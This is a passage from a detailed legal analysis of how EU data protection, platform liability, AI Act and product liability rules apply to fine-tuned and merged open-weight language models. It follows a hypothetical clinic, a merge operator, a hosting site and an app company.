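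The EDPB's opinion treats the quality of the adopter's assessment as a factor and allows the assessment's level of detail to vary. An app company that investigated a base model sensibly and missed something is therefore in a much better position than one that never looked, though the opinion doesn't guarantee that a careful adopter is safe.

That seems a reasonable compromise for base models, and the case for checking is much stronger for a small fine-tune whose maker knows exactly what went into it. But the duty could discourage disclosure. A clinic that honestly describes its letters will put off careful merge operators, while an uploader who leaves the page blank gives them nothing to object to. Few uploaders on Hugging Face disclose their training data, so checks will help only if authorities treat a blank page as a warning, at least when someone wants to use the model for medicine.

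### Fines, orders and requests

A fine punishes the clinic but doesn't change the model's weights, and the patient receives none of the money. It can also take years to collect. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court there must confirm each fine before it becomes payable.

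Authorities can also order a developer to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The EDPB says such an order must be proportionate, taking into account the gravity of the breach, the risks to people, the cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. An authority could plausibly order the clinic to delete its fine-tune, because the clinic can train another one without the letters. It would be much more reluctant to order a base developer to destroy a model that cost millions to train if only a few people's data were involved.

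Either order would cover only the developer's own copies, so the merge would stay online and the app would keep running. The GDPR requires a controller that erases data to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The clinic doesn't know who downloaded its weights, so it may only be able to post a notice where the model used to be. The authority would need a separate order against every other holder it could find, and some of them would be outside the EU.

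Informal pressure has the same limit. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits Ireland's regulator with persuading Meta to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts by nearly a year, and with getting X to stop using EU users' posts to train its Grok chatbot. In both cases, one company controlled the activity and could halt it. With open weights, an authority can deal with a single party only before the upload.

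The patient can act without waiting for an authority. People can demand that a controller erase data it has processed unlawfully and correct data that is wrong, such as a false diagnosis in the app's answer. An app company can correct or block an answer fairly easily, but the model's weights contain no entry for the diagnosis that it could correct or erase.

A controller that can't identify the people in its data doesn't have to honour most individual requests until the person supplies enough information to identify them. The patient may therefore have to tell an anonymous merge operator their name and illness to have both removed. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorised data with the prompt that revealed it, which would at least allow the operator to reproduce the leak.

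Ignoring such a request can be costly. In *Brillen Rottler* (2026), the CJEU held that people can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of their right of access, even if the breach involved no processing of data. The court's reasoning also covers refused erasure requests. Asking for erasure also has a tactical advantage. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the CJEU held in 2025 that the GDPR itself gives people who haven't requested erasure no right to an injunction against future unlawful processing, although national law may.

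### Removing one patient from the weights

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set, without retraining it from scratch. In its July 2026 draft, the EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a model with current techniques. It treats unlearning as a longer-term option that could replace output filters or retraining if algorithms can eventually guarantee deletion. For now, it expects developers to filter the model's output.

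Privacy World objects that a filter hides the data but leaves it in the weights. A search engine can remove a result for one person, and anyone can check that it is gone, but there is no comparable way to remove data from a trained model and check the removal. The objection is especially strong for open weights, because the app company's filter covers only people using its app.

Unlike ordinary training, merging lets the operator remove the clinic's entire contribution by remaking the merge without the clinic's model. In the first section's example, the merged weight was 0.52. If the clinic's fine-tune raised the base value by 0.08, half of that increase, 0.04, went into the merged weight. Without it the weight is 0.48, which is what the operator would have got from the base model and the hobbyist's adapter alone.

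This removes the data of every patient in the letters, but also the medical fluency that made the clinic's model worth including. To remove only one patient's data and keep the fluency, the clinic would have to retrain its model without that patient's letters, and the operator would have to merge the models again. If the diagnosis came from the base developer's web text, the operator could not subtract it, because all the branches started from weights that already contained it.

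Even perfect unlearning would only produce a new file, and people who kept the old one could still extract the diagnosis from it. Those who downloaded the new file could also train it further. Further training can undo a model's safety training, and it may also restore a memory that an unlearning method has suppressed but not erased.

### Compensation for the leak

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the patient must prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them. A controller involved in the unlawful processing is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty specific to processors or departed from the controller's instructions. If several parties are responsible for damage from the same processing, each owes the patient the full amount, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares.

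The damage need not be financial. In *Brillen Rottler*, the CJEU confirmed that losing control of one's data can be enough, even if nobody misuses it, and that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. But the claimant must show that they suffered harm, and a fear of future misuse must be well founded. *Violation du RGPD* (Wery, 2026) reports that France's highest civil court overturned a €5,000 award to a dismissed bank employee because the lower court had presumed that a GDPR breach caused harm.

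The patient in the running example has a good claim on this point. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank employee mistakenly sent a job applicant's details to an outsider. The CJEU held that feelings such as fear or annoyance count as damage if the claimant proves them. It also held that compensation doesn't increase with the controller's degree of fault, so the patient wouldn't receive more if the clinic had been reckless. Awards can be small. In 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay someone €400 for unlawfully transferring their data to the United States. That ruling is now under appeal, according to Mondaq.

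The clinic is the most obvious defendant, since the leak would not have happened without its upload. The app company disclosed the diagnosis, so it would have to prove that it was not responsible for this, which is hard if it never tested the model for personal data. It could not avoid liability by arguing that the diagnosis was already in a public file. In a case about customer data stolen from a music streaming service, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an earlier hack of the same data could at most affect the amount of compensation, as Allnutt and Becker explain.

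The merge operator's liability depends largely on the checks described above. If the clinic's page mentioned patient letters and the operator merged the model anyway, it can hardly deny all responsibility. If the page falsely said the letters were invented and the operator tested the model, it has a much better defence. The patient has no claim against the hobbyist, and none against the base developer unless the diagnosis came from the base model.

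Suppose a court awards the patient €2,000 and finds that the clinic and the app company were both responsible for the same processing, with the clinic three-quarters to blame. The patient can collect the full amount from the app company, which can then recover €1,500 from the clinic. If the court instead treats the upload and the app's answer as separate processing, Article 82's rule on full liability doesn't apply. The patient would then have to show what damage each breach caused, though both probably contributed to the same distress. The app company would need a basis in national law to recover anything from the clinic.

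The clinic's other patients are in a weaker position. The same model was trained on their letters and strangers have downloaded it, but nobody may ever have extracted anything about them. Allnutt and Becker think a claimant will arguably have to show that a third party accessed the data, and courts haven't settled whether possessing a file of weights counts as access to a letter that someone could extract from it. A patient whose letter comes out in a test would at least have evidence that the fear is well founded.

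## Whether the site that hosts the weights is responsible

The patient may never learn who the merge operator is, but can easily find the site that hosts the merge. Unlike any single uploader, the site can also take down the clinic's upload, the merge and any later versions. It cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Sites that store other people's uploads have long relied on the EU's hosting exemption, introduced in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and now in Articles 6 and 8 of the Digital Services Act. A company that stores information at a user's request isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. Governments also can't make it monitor everything it stores. In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an online marketplace couldn't use this exemption to escape its duties under the GDPR.

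### The false advertisement

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number without her consent. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A second court reversed the award because it regarded Russmedia as only a host, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance.

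Advocate General Szpunar largely took Russmedia's side in February 2025. He considered the marketplace only a processor of the personal data in advertisements, with no duty to check every advertisement before publication. But he thought it was a controller of its advertisers' own registration data and should verify their identities.

The Grand Chamber disagreed in the CJEU's *X v Russmedia Digital SRL* (2025), and held that the marketplace and the anonymous advertiser were joint controllers of the publication. The advertiser had mainly decided why and how to publish the woman's data, but the advertisement reached the public only through the marketplace. It made no difference that Russmedia had not written the advertisement or known it was false. Before publication, the operator of such a marketplace must take appropriate measures to:

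1. identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about someone's health or sex life;
2. collect and verify the advertiser's identity, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes; and
3. if not, refuse to publish, unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another GDPR exemption applies.

The operator must also try to prevent other websites from copying such advertisements, though copying doesn't by itself prove that the operator's measures were inadequate. An operator that breaches any of these duties can't rely on the hosting exemption as a defence, because the e-Commerce Directive leaves data protection to the GDPR. The exemption can still apply to other kinds of claim.

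### What made the marketplace a controller

A controller must have purposes of its own, and the CJEU found evidence of these in Russmedia's terms. The terms let the company use, distribute, modify and translate advertisements, pass them to partners, and remove them without a valid reason. The Court concluded that Russmedia published the advertisements at least partly for its own commercial benefit. BlnBDI (2025), Berlin's data protection authority, also stressed these terms in its first reaction to the judgment, which suggests that a site with narrower terms might not count as a controller.

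However, the judgment doesn't depend on the terms alone. An operator also helps determine the means of publication if it decides who sees an advertisement, how and for how long it appears, or how the site classifies it. Most websites with a search page do something similar. Taylor Wessing (2025) struggled to think of any platform for user content that would not be a controller. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, thought the case might be unique to its facts, but saw little in the reasoning that would limit it to advertisements.

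Anonymity and sensitive data mostly affected the extent of Russmedia's duties. Anonymous posting made it easier to publish a stranger's data without consent, and joint controllers can't divide their duties if one doesn't know who the other is. The duty to check in advance applies where the operator knows, or ought to know, that users are generally liable to post sensitive data.

### How Hugging Face compares

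No ruling applies *Russmedia* to model weights, but if the clinic's weights contain personal data, the comparison is fairly close. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) include a licence clause that sets out the rights the company takes. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same clause in April 2026 in *Hugging Face Platform Content License*.

| | Russmedia | Hugging Face |
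|---|---|---|
| Rights over uploads | Use, copy, distribute, modify, translate, pass to partners | Use, display, publish, copy, distribute and make derivative works, "to provide Services" and as its terms otherwise permit |
| Removal | At any time, without a valid reason | At any time, at its discretion, if it has a concern |
| Income | Fees for some advertisements | Paid services, including ones that run hosted models |
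| Presentation | Organised listings of advertisements | Search, filters, and lists by downloads or current popularity |
| User's identity | Anonymous posting allowed | Email address, username and full name, which must be accurate |
| Material | Text and photographs that anyone can read | Weights, usually with a description |

The merge operator found the clinic's weights through the site, just as readers found the false advertisement through the marketplace. Hugging Face decides how visitors search its public collection of models. It also has a commercial interest in that collection being large, because it sells services for running the models.

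In the site's defence, it takes its licence mainly to provide its services and promises not to sell what people upload, whereas Russmedia had reserved the right to hand advertisements to its partners. But the licence's limited purpose may not help the site much. In May 2026, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a paper on the ruling, HmbBfDI's *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) ("Practical consequences of the Russmedia judgment"). It describes the rights that Facebook and YouTube take as similar in breadth to Russmedia's, even though the terms it quotes from both companies tie those rights to providing the service.

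The commissioner also treats ranking as a sign of a platform's own interest if the ranking serves the platform's economic interests. That is easier to show for a feed that sells advertising than for a list of models sorted by downloads. Even so, the CJEU's threshold for joint control is so low that Hugging Face would probably be a joint controller of the clinic's publication. Its position would be even weaker if the stranger had obtained the diagnosis from a copy of the merge running on Hugging Face's servers, because the company would then be doing more than storing a file.

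The site's terms require uploaders to indemnify it against claims over their content. For a free service, they also cap its liability to the user "or any third party" at $50. The patient never agreed to that cap, so it should not affect a GDPR claim, but the site could try to recover from the clinic whatever it had to pay.

### What a hosting site could check

Software can't search a file of weights for a patient's diagnosis the way it can search an advertisement for a phone number or a description of someone's sex life. The site could prompt each model for diagnoses, but it doesn't know the patients' names, and about 2.9 million models are already online. If an automated test wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to examine 29,000 harmless models.

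The model's page is much easier to check. If the clinic wrote there that it had trained the model on patients' letters, a keyword search would find the statement. The site could also ask every uploader whether the training data included health records about real people. Some would lie or not know, but the question would catch a clinic that had not thought about the problem. A false answer would also help the patient prove who was to blame.

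The Court's second step makes little sense for such a model. An advertiser may be the person in the advertisement, but a clinic that uploads a model trained on thousands of letters is not the patients those letters describe. The site would have to go straight to the third step and ask for the patients' explicit consent or another exemption. The clinic probably has neither, so the site would have to refuse the upload.

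The duty to prevent copying is even harder to apply here, since people upload open weights so that others can copy them. The site could require downloaders to identify themselves, but that would only record who downloaded the file. If the weights contain health data, only refusing to publish them is likely to prevent copying.

Whether the site must check models in advance depends on what it ought to know about them. It's hard to argue that models in general are likely to reveal health data, but much easier to argue this about medical fine-tunes whose pages mention real patient records. A court could therefore require the site to check those fine-tunes but not most other uploads.

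Hugging Face also hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, according to its documentation. If the clinic had uploaded the letters as a public dataset, anyone could have read them, and the site would have found it much harder to distinguish its position from Russmedia's.

### How authorities and courts have used the ruling

HmbBfDI applies only part of the ruling to social media. Once someone reports unlawful sensitive data, a platform that is a controller must remove it and take reasonable measures to stop recognisably identical content from reappearing, a procedure the paper calls "notice and sweep". The commissioner rejects a general duty to identify private users or screen their posts, because that could delay or block lawful speech. Business and organisational accounts get less protection, and a platform may have to check their identities and sensitive content in advance.

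On a model-hosting site, the clinic would fall into the stricter group and a merge operator working alone at home into the more lenient one. This division is workable because the clinic is the party that has the letters. But the site would then host the merge without checking it, and freedom of expression, the commissioner's reason for leniency, is less obviously at stake when someone uploads 8 billion weights than when someone posts an opinion.

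A sweep would also catch fewer copies of a model than of a picture or text. After removing the clinic's model, the site could compute a digital fingerprint of the file and block any identical upload. But storing the weights less precisely, or merging them with another model, changes the fingerprint. Tools that compare weights can find these modified versions, but somebody would still have to test whether each one reveals the diagnosis. The commissioner relies on earlier CJEU case law under which platforms need not independently assess whether content is equivalent. The patient might therefore have to report each merge separately.

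All this is hypothetical for Hamburg, whose commissioner argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data. But another authority could follow the EDPB on weights and Hamburg on platforms.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon decide how widely a host must search for similar versions of content it has removed. The politician Renate Künast sued Meta over a picture that paired her photograph with an invented quotation. Meta removed the picture after she reported it but refused to keep similar versions off Facebook, and the lower courts ruled in her favour. The Federal Court had paused the case to wait for the decision in *Russmedia*, and Künast's case was still pending in June, according to the law firm Loschelder (2026).

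Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) argues that, after the CJEU's ruling, nobody can lawfully run a website with user content in the EU. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* is more measured, but questions whether the duties are proportionate and feasible for small firms and for platforms with many advertisements. The Court requires only that measures be appropriate to the risk, and courts must assess them case by case. That should spare a hosting site from testing every model for every possible name. But a site that misses one medical model won't know whether its measures were good enough until a court rules.

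GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, also warns that a platform that actively reviews content might no longer be neutral enough to use the hosting exemption for other claims. This concern is largely resolved by Article 7 of the DSA, under which a platform doesn't lose the exemption merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith or takes steps that the law requires.

### The wrong dose

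The injured user's claim doesn't concern personal data, so the hosting exemption could still protect the site. But recent rulings have narrowed the exemption. The CJEU's *Press Release No 87/26* (2026) summarises a June judgment that partly concerned Coyote System, a French company that passes drivers' reports of roadside checks to other drivers. A provider loses the exemption if it uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order to pass on users' information, because it then has control over that information. The law firm De Bandt notes that the Court left the French court to decide whether Coyote's algorithm gave the company that control.

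In September, a Frankfurt court held that Meta's advertising auction and feed ranking gave it control over fake investment advertisements. Meta faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each one (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) objects that the ruling ignores the fraudsters and holds platforms to an unrealistic standard.

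The law firm Dreyfus (2026) reads the June judgment as keeping the exemption for technical processing that only makes information easier to find. A search box for models seems to qualify, but a list of models the site chose to promote might not.

Losing the exemption wouldn't make Hugging Face liable for the injury, because the user would still need a law that creates liability. Under the PLD, an online platform on which consumers make contracts with traders can be liable in the same way as a distributor if it presents a product so that an average consumer would think the platform itself, or someone under its control, was supplying it. Even then, the platform is liable only if the injured person can't identify a manufacturer or another primarily liable business in the EU, and the platform doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

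A free download from a page showing the merge operator's username hardly fits that description. The injured user also got the app from the app company, so if that company is based in the EU, the user already has a manufacturer to sue. The rule would be more relevant if a site sold consumers access to a trader's medical chatbot under the site's own branding, though the site might then count as a manufacturer itself.

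## Whether fine-tuning or merging makes someone a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act is clearer about hosting sites than the GDPR is. If a developer uploads a general-purpose AI model to a site that someone else runs, the developer is the model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act defines a provider as whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. The base developer clearly meets this definition. The clinic, the hobbyist and the merge operator also published files under their own names, but they started from a model that already had a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't settle who must comply once somebody modifies a model, and that the Commission's guidelines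 are meant to fill this gap. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### What a model provider must do

The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total used in training is the model's training compute.

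The provider of a general-purpose model must:

1. keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
2. give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content used for training; and
5. appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

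None of these duties sets a standard for how safe the model's answers must be. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that level.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

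### What open-source providers can skip

A provider that releases a model as open source is exempt from the first, second and fifth duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train the model.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use or a requirement to buy a separate licence above a certain number of users disqualifies it. It is less certain whether OpenRAIL licences, which list forbidden uses, qualify. The Commission rejects most restrictions on use but accepts proportionate ones that address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on medical advice might be accepted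 on that basis.

The provider also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Requiring personal data in return for access counts as charging unless the data is used only for the model's security. This could conflict with data protection. If a base developer recorded who downloaded its weights so that it could forward erasure requests to them, it might lose the relief, because it would be using the data for privacy rather than security.

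### The one-third threshold

The Commission considers someone who modifies another company's model to be the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Most models in each category took more compute than the category's minimum, so a modifier without the real figure will usually face a lower threshold than one who has it.

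Someone who passes the threshold has duties only for the modification. The clinic, for example, would have to describe its letters and how it used them, but not the base developer's web text. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models.

None of this applies when the original provider modifies its own model. The Commission would treat all the versions that the provider merged and retrained as one model, even if the work continued for years.

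The Commission appears to have kept the threshold since it published the guidelines in July 2025. Its online answers to common questions repeat both the one-third figure and the fallback values, and they are recent enough to mention the Digital Omnibus proposal. The part of the omnibus that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mainly concern finished AI systems. They include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, but no new test for people who modify models.

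### The threshold applied to the clinic and the merge

For a typical language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Roughly two are for predicting the next token, and four are for working out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the base developer trained its 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and the clinic's letters come to 100 million tokens:

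| Step | Calculation | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | |
| One-third threshold | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Clinic's full fine-tune | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.002% |
| Merging two fine-tunes | 6 × 8 billion | about 5 × 10¹⁰ | one five-trillionth |

The clinic's fine-tuning used one 50,000th of the threshold compute. To reach the threshold, the clinic would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion letters of 500 tokens each. Even the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 7,000 times what the clinic used. The hobbyist's adapter would take somewhat less compute than full fine-tuning on the same amount of text.

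The merge also takes six operations per weight: two subtractions to find what each fine-tune changed, two multiplications by λ and two additions. But the operator does this only once, so the merge takes about as much arithmetic as training on a single token. Folding the adapter into the base beforehand adds a little more. Each extra fine-tune would add three operations per weight, so an operator would have to merge about 10 trillion fine-tunes to reach the threshold, over three million times the number of models on Hugging Face.

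The arithmetic of merging therefore takes too few operations to reach the threshold, however much the merge changes the model's behaviour. Setting λ to 0.1 takes as many operations as setting it to 0.9, even though one merge might be harmless and the other might output patients' diagnoses.

One passage in the guidelines complicates this result by requiring developers to include the compute that trained the combined weights when they estimate a merged model's cumulative compute. If that compute also counted toward the modification, the base model's 7.2 × 10²³ operations would immediately put the operator over the threshold. However, the same passage covers anyone who starts training from existing weights, as every fine-tune uploader does, so this reading would make almost every modifier a provider, whereas the Commission expects few to be. A court might at most count the training behind the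 fine-tunes themselves. The operator would then need to merge 50,000 fine-tunes like the clinic's, or include one whose maker had already trained it past the threshold.

The passage makes more sense as a way of checking whether a finished model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, but it still leaves a gap. If a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and two fine-tunes each added 0.6 × 10²⁴, each fine-tuned model would total 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. A merge of the two would total 10.2 × 10²⁴, just over it, if the base is counted once. But nobody who modified the model used close to a third of the original compute, so it's unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

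The merge operator could still count as a provider, because the one-third threshold only indicates whether a change is significant. The European Commission could conceivably decide that an unusual merge had transformed a model's capabilities. But its *General FAQ* presents the threshold as the condition for becoming a provider and says modifiers are expected to meet it only in "exceptional circumstances". The hobbyist and the operator can also argue that they aren't supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, as a provider must. Although a free release can count as commercial activity, a private person's upload may not.

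Staying below the threshold doesn't protect anyone from a claim for compensation. The guidelines expressly exclude liability law, which weakens the proposal to use the AI Act's definition of a provider to determine who is a manufacturer under the PLD.

### Compute or risk as the trigger

The Commission wanted a test that small developers could apply without studying everything their model can do. A modifier can estimate compute from the number of weights and the amount of training text. The Commission also expects modifications above the threshold to involve a lot of new data and to change a model significantly. It thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a change will affect systemic risk. It accepts that compute is an imperfect measure and may replace it as the technology develops.

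Evidence collected by Williams and colleagues suggests that the measure is very imperfect. They cite research by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model without expensive retraining. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. A modifier can thus change a model's capabilities considerably while staying far below the one-third threshold. Removing safeguards can cost even less, and it may happen by accident, since other researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

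Hacker and Holweg think the gap in the rules matters because so many people now customise general-purpose models, including for medicine and finance. Their proposed review of likely harms is meant to catch cases the rules miss.

The way the threshold scales is also hard to justify. The Commission measures a modification against the original model's compute because larger models take more compute to modify. But the original figure also depends on how much text the base developer used. If the same 8 billion weights had been trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the clinic's threshold would have doubled to 4.8 × 10²³, even though its fine-tune would have taken the same compute and the letters would have been just as sensitive.

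A risk-based test also has problems. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to report it, and an honest hobbyist may not know what to look for. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. This is weak evidence for requiring a formal review from the makers of hundreds of thousands of fine-tunes.

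In the running example, a lower threshold would do little to prevent the wrong dose. As a provider, the merge operator would have to document the merged model but wouldn't have to test it on questions about medicines. The lack of a training summary is a more serious problem. If the clinic had been required to publish one, the operator could have learned about the patients' letters before merging. Lawmakers could require a summary from anyone who fine-tunes on sensitive data, however much compute they use. This would be a small burden, especially since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out that modifiers usually need such records for other purposes.

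The critics have a stronger case when a model has systemic risk, because its provider must do more than produce documents. Someone could remove such a model's safety training with a handful of examples and remain far below the threshold. The Commission's reasoning about foreseeability implies that the original provider should anticipate small changes like this. Williams and colleagues also expect that duties on original developers will be necessary. But one measure they consider, restricting which modifications people can make, is hard to enforce once anyone can download the weights. They therefore recommend that lawmakers prepare targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

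### How a change of purpose makes someone a provider

The AI Act's separate rules for finished systems depend on what a system is for, not on how much compute anyone used. Weights become an AI system only when combined with other components, such as a user interface. The app company added an interface and offered the app to the public under its own name, so it is the AI system's provider even if it never changed the weights.

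Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that changes the purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk becomes the system's provider. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of a third party that puts a chatbot to a high-risk use. Suppose the merge operator had offered the merged model through a web page for general conversation, and the app company had relaunched that page as a medical adviser. The app company would have become the provider of the new high-risk system, and the merge operator would no longer have been responsible for it as provider.

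The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include health advice in general. But an AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that device. Software that recommends a dose for a particular person is likely to meet this condition, while an app that only explains what a medicine does may not.

The company can't settle the question with a disclaimer alone. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a system's purpose depends on its instructions, advertising and technical documents, as Mayer Brown explains. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses. An app company that called its product a lifestyle companion but advertised it with questions about doses would probably still be offering it for medical use.

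The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and have the system assessed before launch. The app company would find the data requirement especially hard to meet because it has never seen the letters or the hobbyist's conversations, and the AI Act didn't require either uploader to document them. If the base model qualifies for the open-source relief, its developer doesn't have to supply the usual documentation either. The company might have to abandon the merge and choose a model whose makers can answer its questions.

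The omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the app came out in 2027, the user could be injured before the AI Act's high-risk rules applied to it, although medical device law would still apply if the app is a medical device. The app must already tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

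## Whether free open-source release leaves victims without a defendant

The hobbyist and the merge operator are unlikely to be providers under the AI Act, and they may escape product liability too. Article 2(2) of the EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies non-commercially. If everyone who worked on a model gave it away, a person injured by it might be unable to hold any of them liable under the directive.

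The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (PLD, 2024) says that liability could hamper innovation and research. It describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. Contributing to such software doesn't count as supplying a product, and neither does uploading it to an open repository, unless the uploader does so commercially.

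A business that builds the free software into its own product is liable for defects in it, while the person who gave it away remains exempt. In the running example, the injured user can claim the full €60,000 from the app company, even if the fault lies in the hobbyist's adapter. But the PLD lets a company that has paid compensation recover a share only from others who are liable under the directive. The app company would need some other ground in national law to recover anything from an exempt hobbyist.

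### When giving software away is commercial

Supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity under the PLD. The preamble gives the example of products given away in a sponsoring campaign. It also treats software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive doesn't define commercial activity any further, and it is too new for courts to have done so.

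The closest guide is the European Commission's work on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), an EU law on the security of digital products that treats free software in a similar way. The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 works through 20 or so examples, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the final version, adopted in July, draws the same main distinctions. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't interpret the PLD, but a court could reasonably consult it. Applied to the hobbyist, it suggests these answers:

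| What the hobbyist does | Is the free adapter commercial? |
|---|---|
| Adds a donation link to the page | No, even if donations exceed the costs |
| Gives security fixes and new versions only to donors | Yes, because the donation works as a price |
| Sells optional training in how to use the adapter | No |
| Adds a feature that a company paid for, then publishes it for everyone | No |
| Sells an improved version alongside the free one | No, but the paid version is |
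| Puts the adapter in a free app that sells extra services | Yes, as part of the app |
| Requires users' data for advertising | Yes |

The PLD covers software that runs only on the supplier's servers, which the CRA generally doesn't. If the hobbyist charged people to chat with the companion model online, that service would be a commercial product. The downloadable file could remain exempt, by analogy with the paid and free versions in the table. Because the app company's user was injured by a model built from the free file, the hobbyist's subscription income might not affect that user's claim.

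A promotional upload is harder to classify. If the hobbyist is a freelance programmer who publishes adapters to attract clients, the CRA guidance on optional paid services supports the exemption, but the PLD's reference to sponsoring campaigns weighs against it. According to the draft guidance, whether an activity is commercial depends partly on how regularly someone supplies products and what they intend. A steady series of releases, each advertising the programmer's rates, might therefore count as commercial, though one adapter on the programmer's page probably wouldn't.

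The merge operator can rely on the same arguments as the hobbyist. The clinic's position is less certain. It gave the weights away but may have used the model to draft its own letters, and the preamble treats products made for publicly funded services as commercial. A court could therefore find that the clinic put the model into service in its own work and still regard the upload as non-commercial.

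### A large company's free release

Suppose the base developer publishes its weights under Apache 2.0 and also sells access to the same model on its own servers. Under the draft CRA guidance, a free version and a nearly identical paid version are separate products, and only the paid one is on the market. A free programming library isn't on the market either, even if the company that gives it away also uses it in a product it sells. On this reasoning, the base developer's free weights would be exempt even though the company earns billions from related services.

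There are good reasons not to apply that reasoning to the PLD. The CRA's preamble states that providing free software isn't commercial if its maker doesn't monetise it, and the PLD's preamble contains no such sentence. The CRA can also leave a company that publishes free software with some lighter security duties, as what it calls an open-source steward. The PLD has no intermediate category, so a company that qualifies for the exemption owes the injured person nothing under the directive. A free model that brings customers to a company's cloud service also resembles a sponsoring campaign more than a hobbyist's upload.

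Companies could also argue from the wording of Article 2(2), which exempts software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. This could mean that non-commercial supply is enough, even if paid engineers did all the development. The preamble somewhat supports this reading, because its examples of commercial software depend on what the supplier gets in return. But the company would still have to show that its supply was non-commercial.

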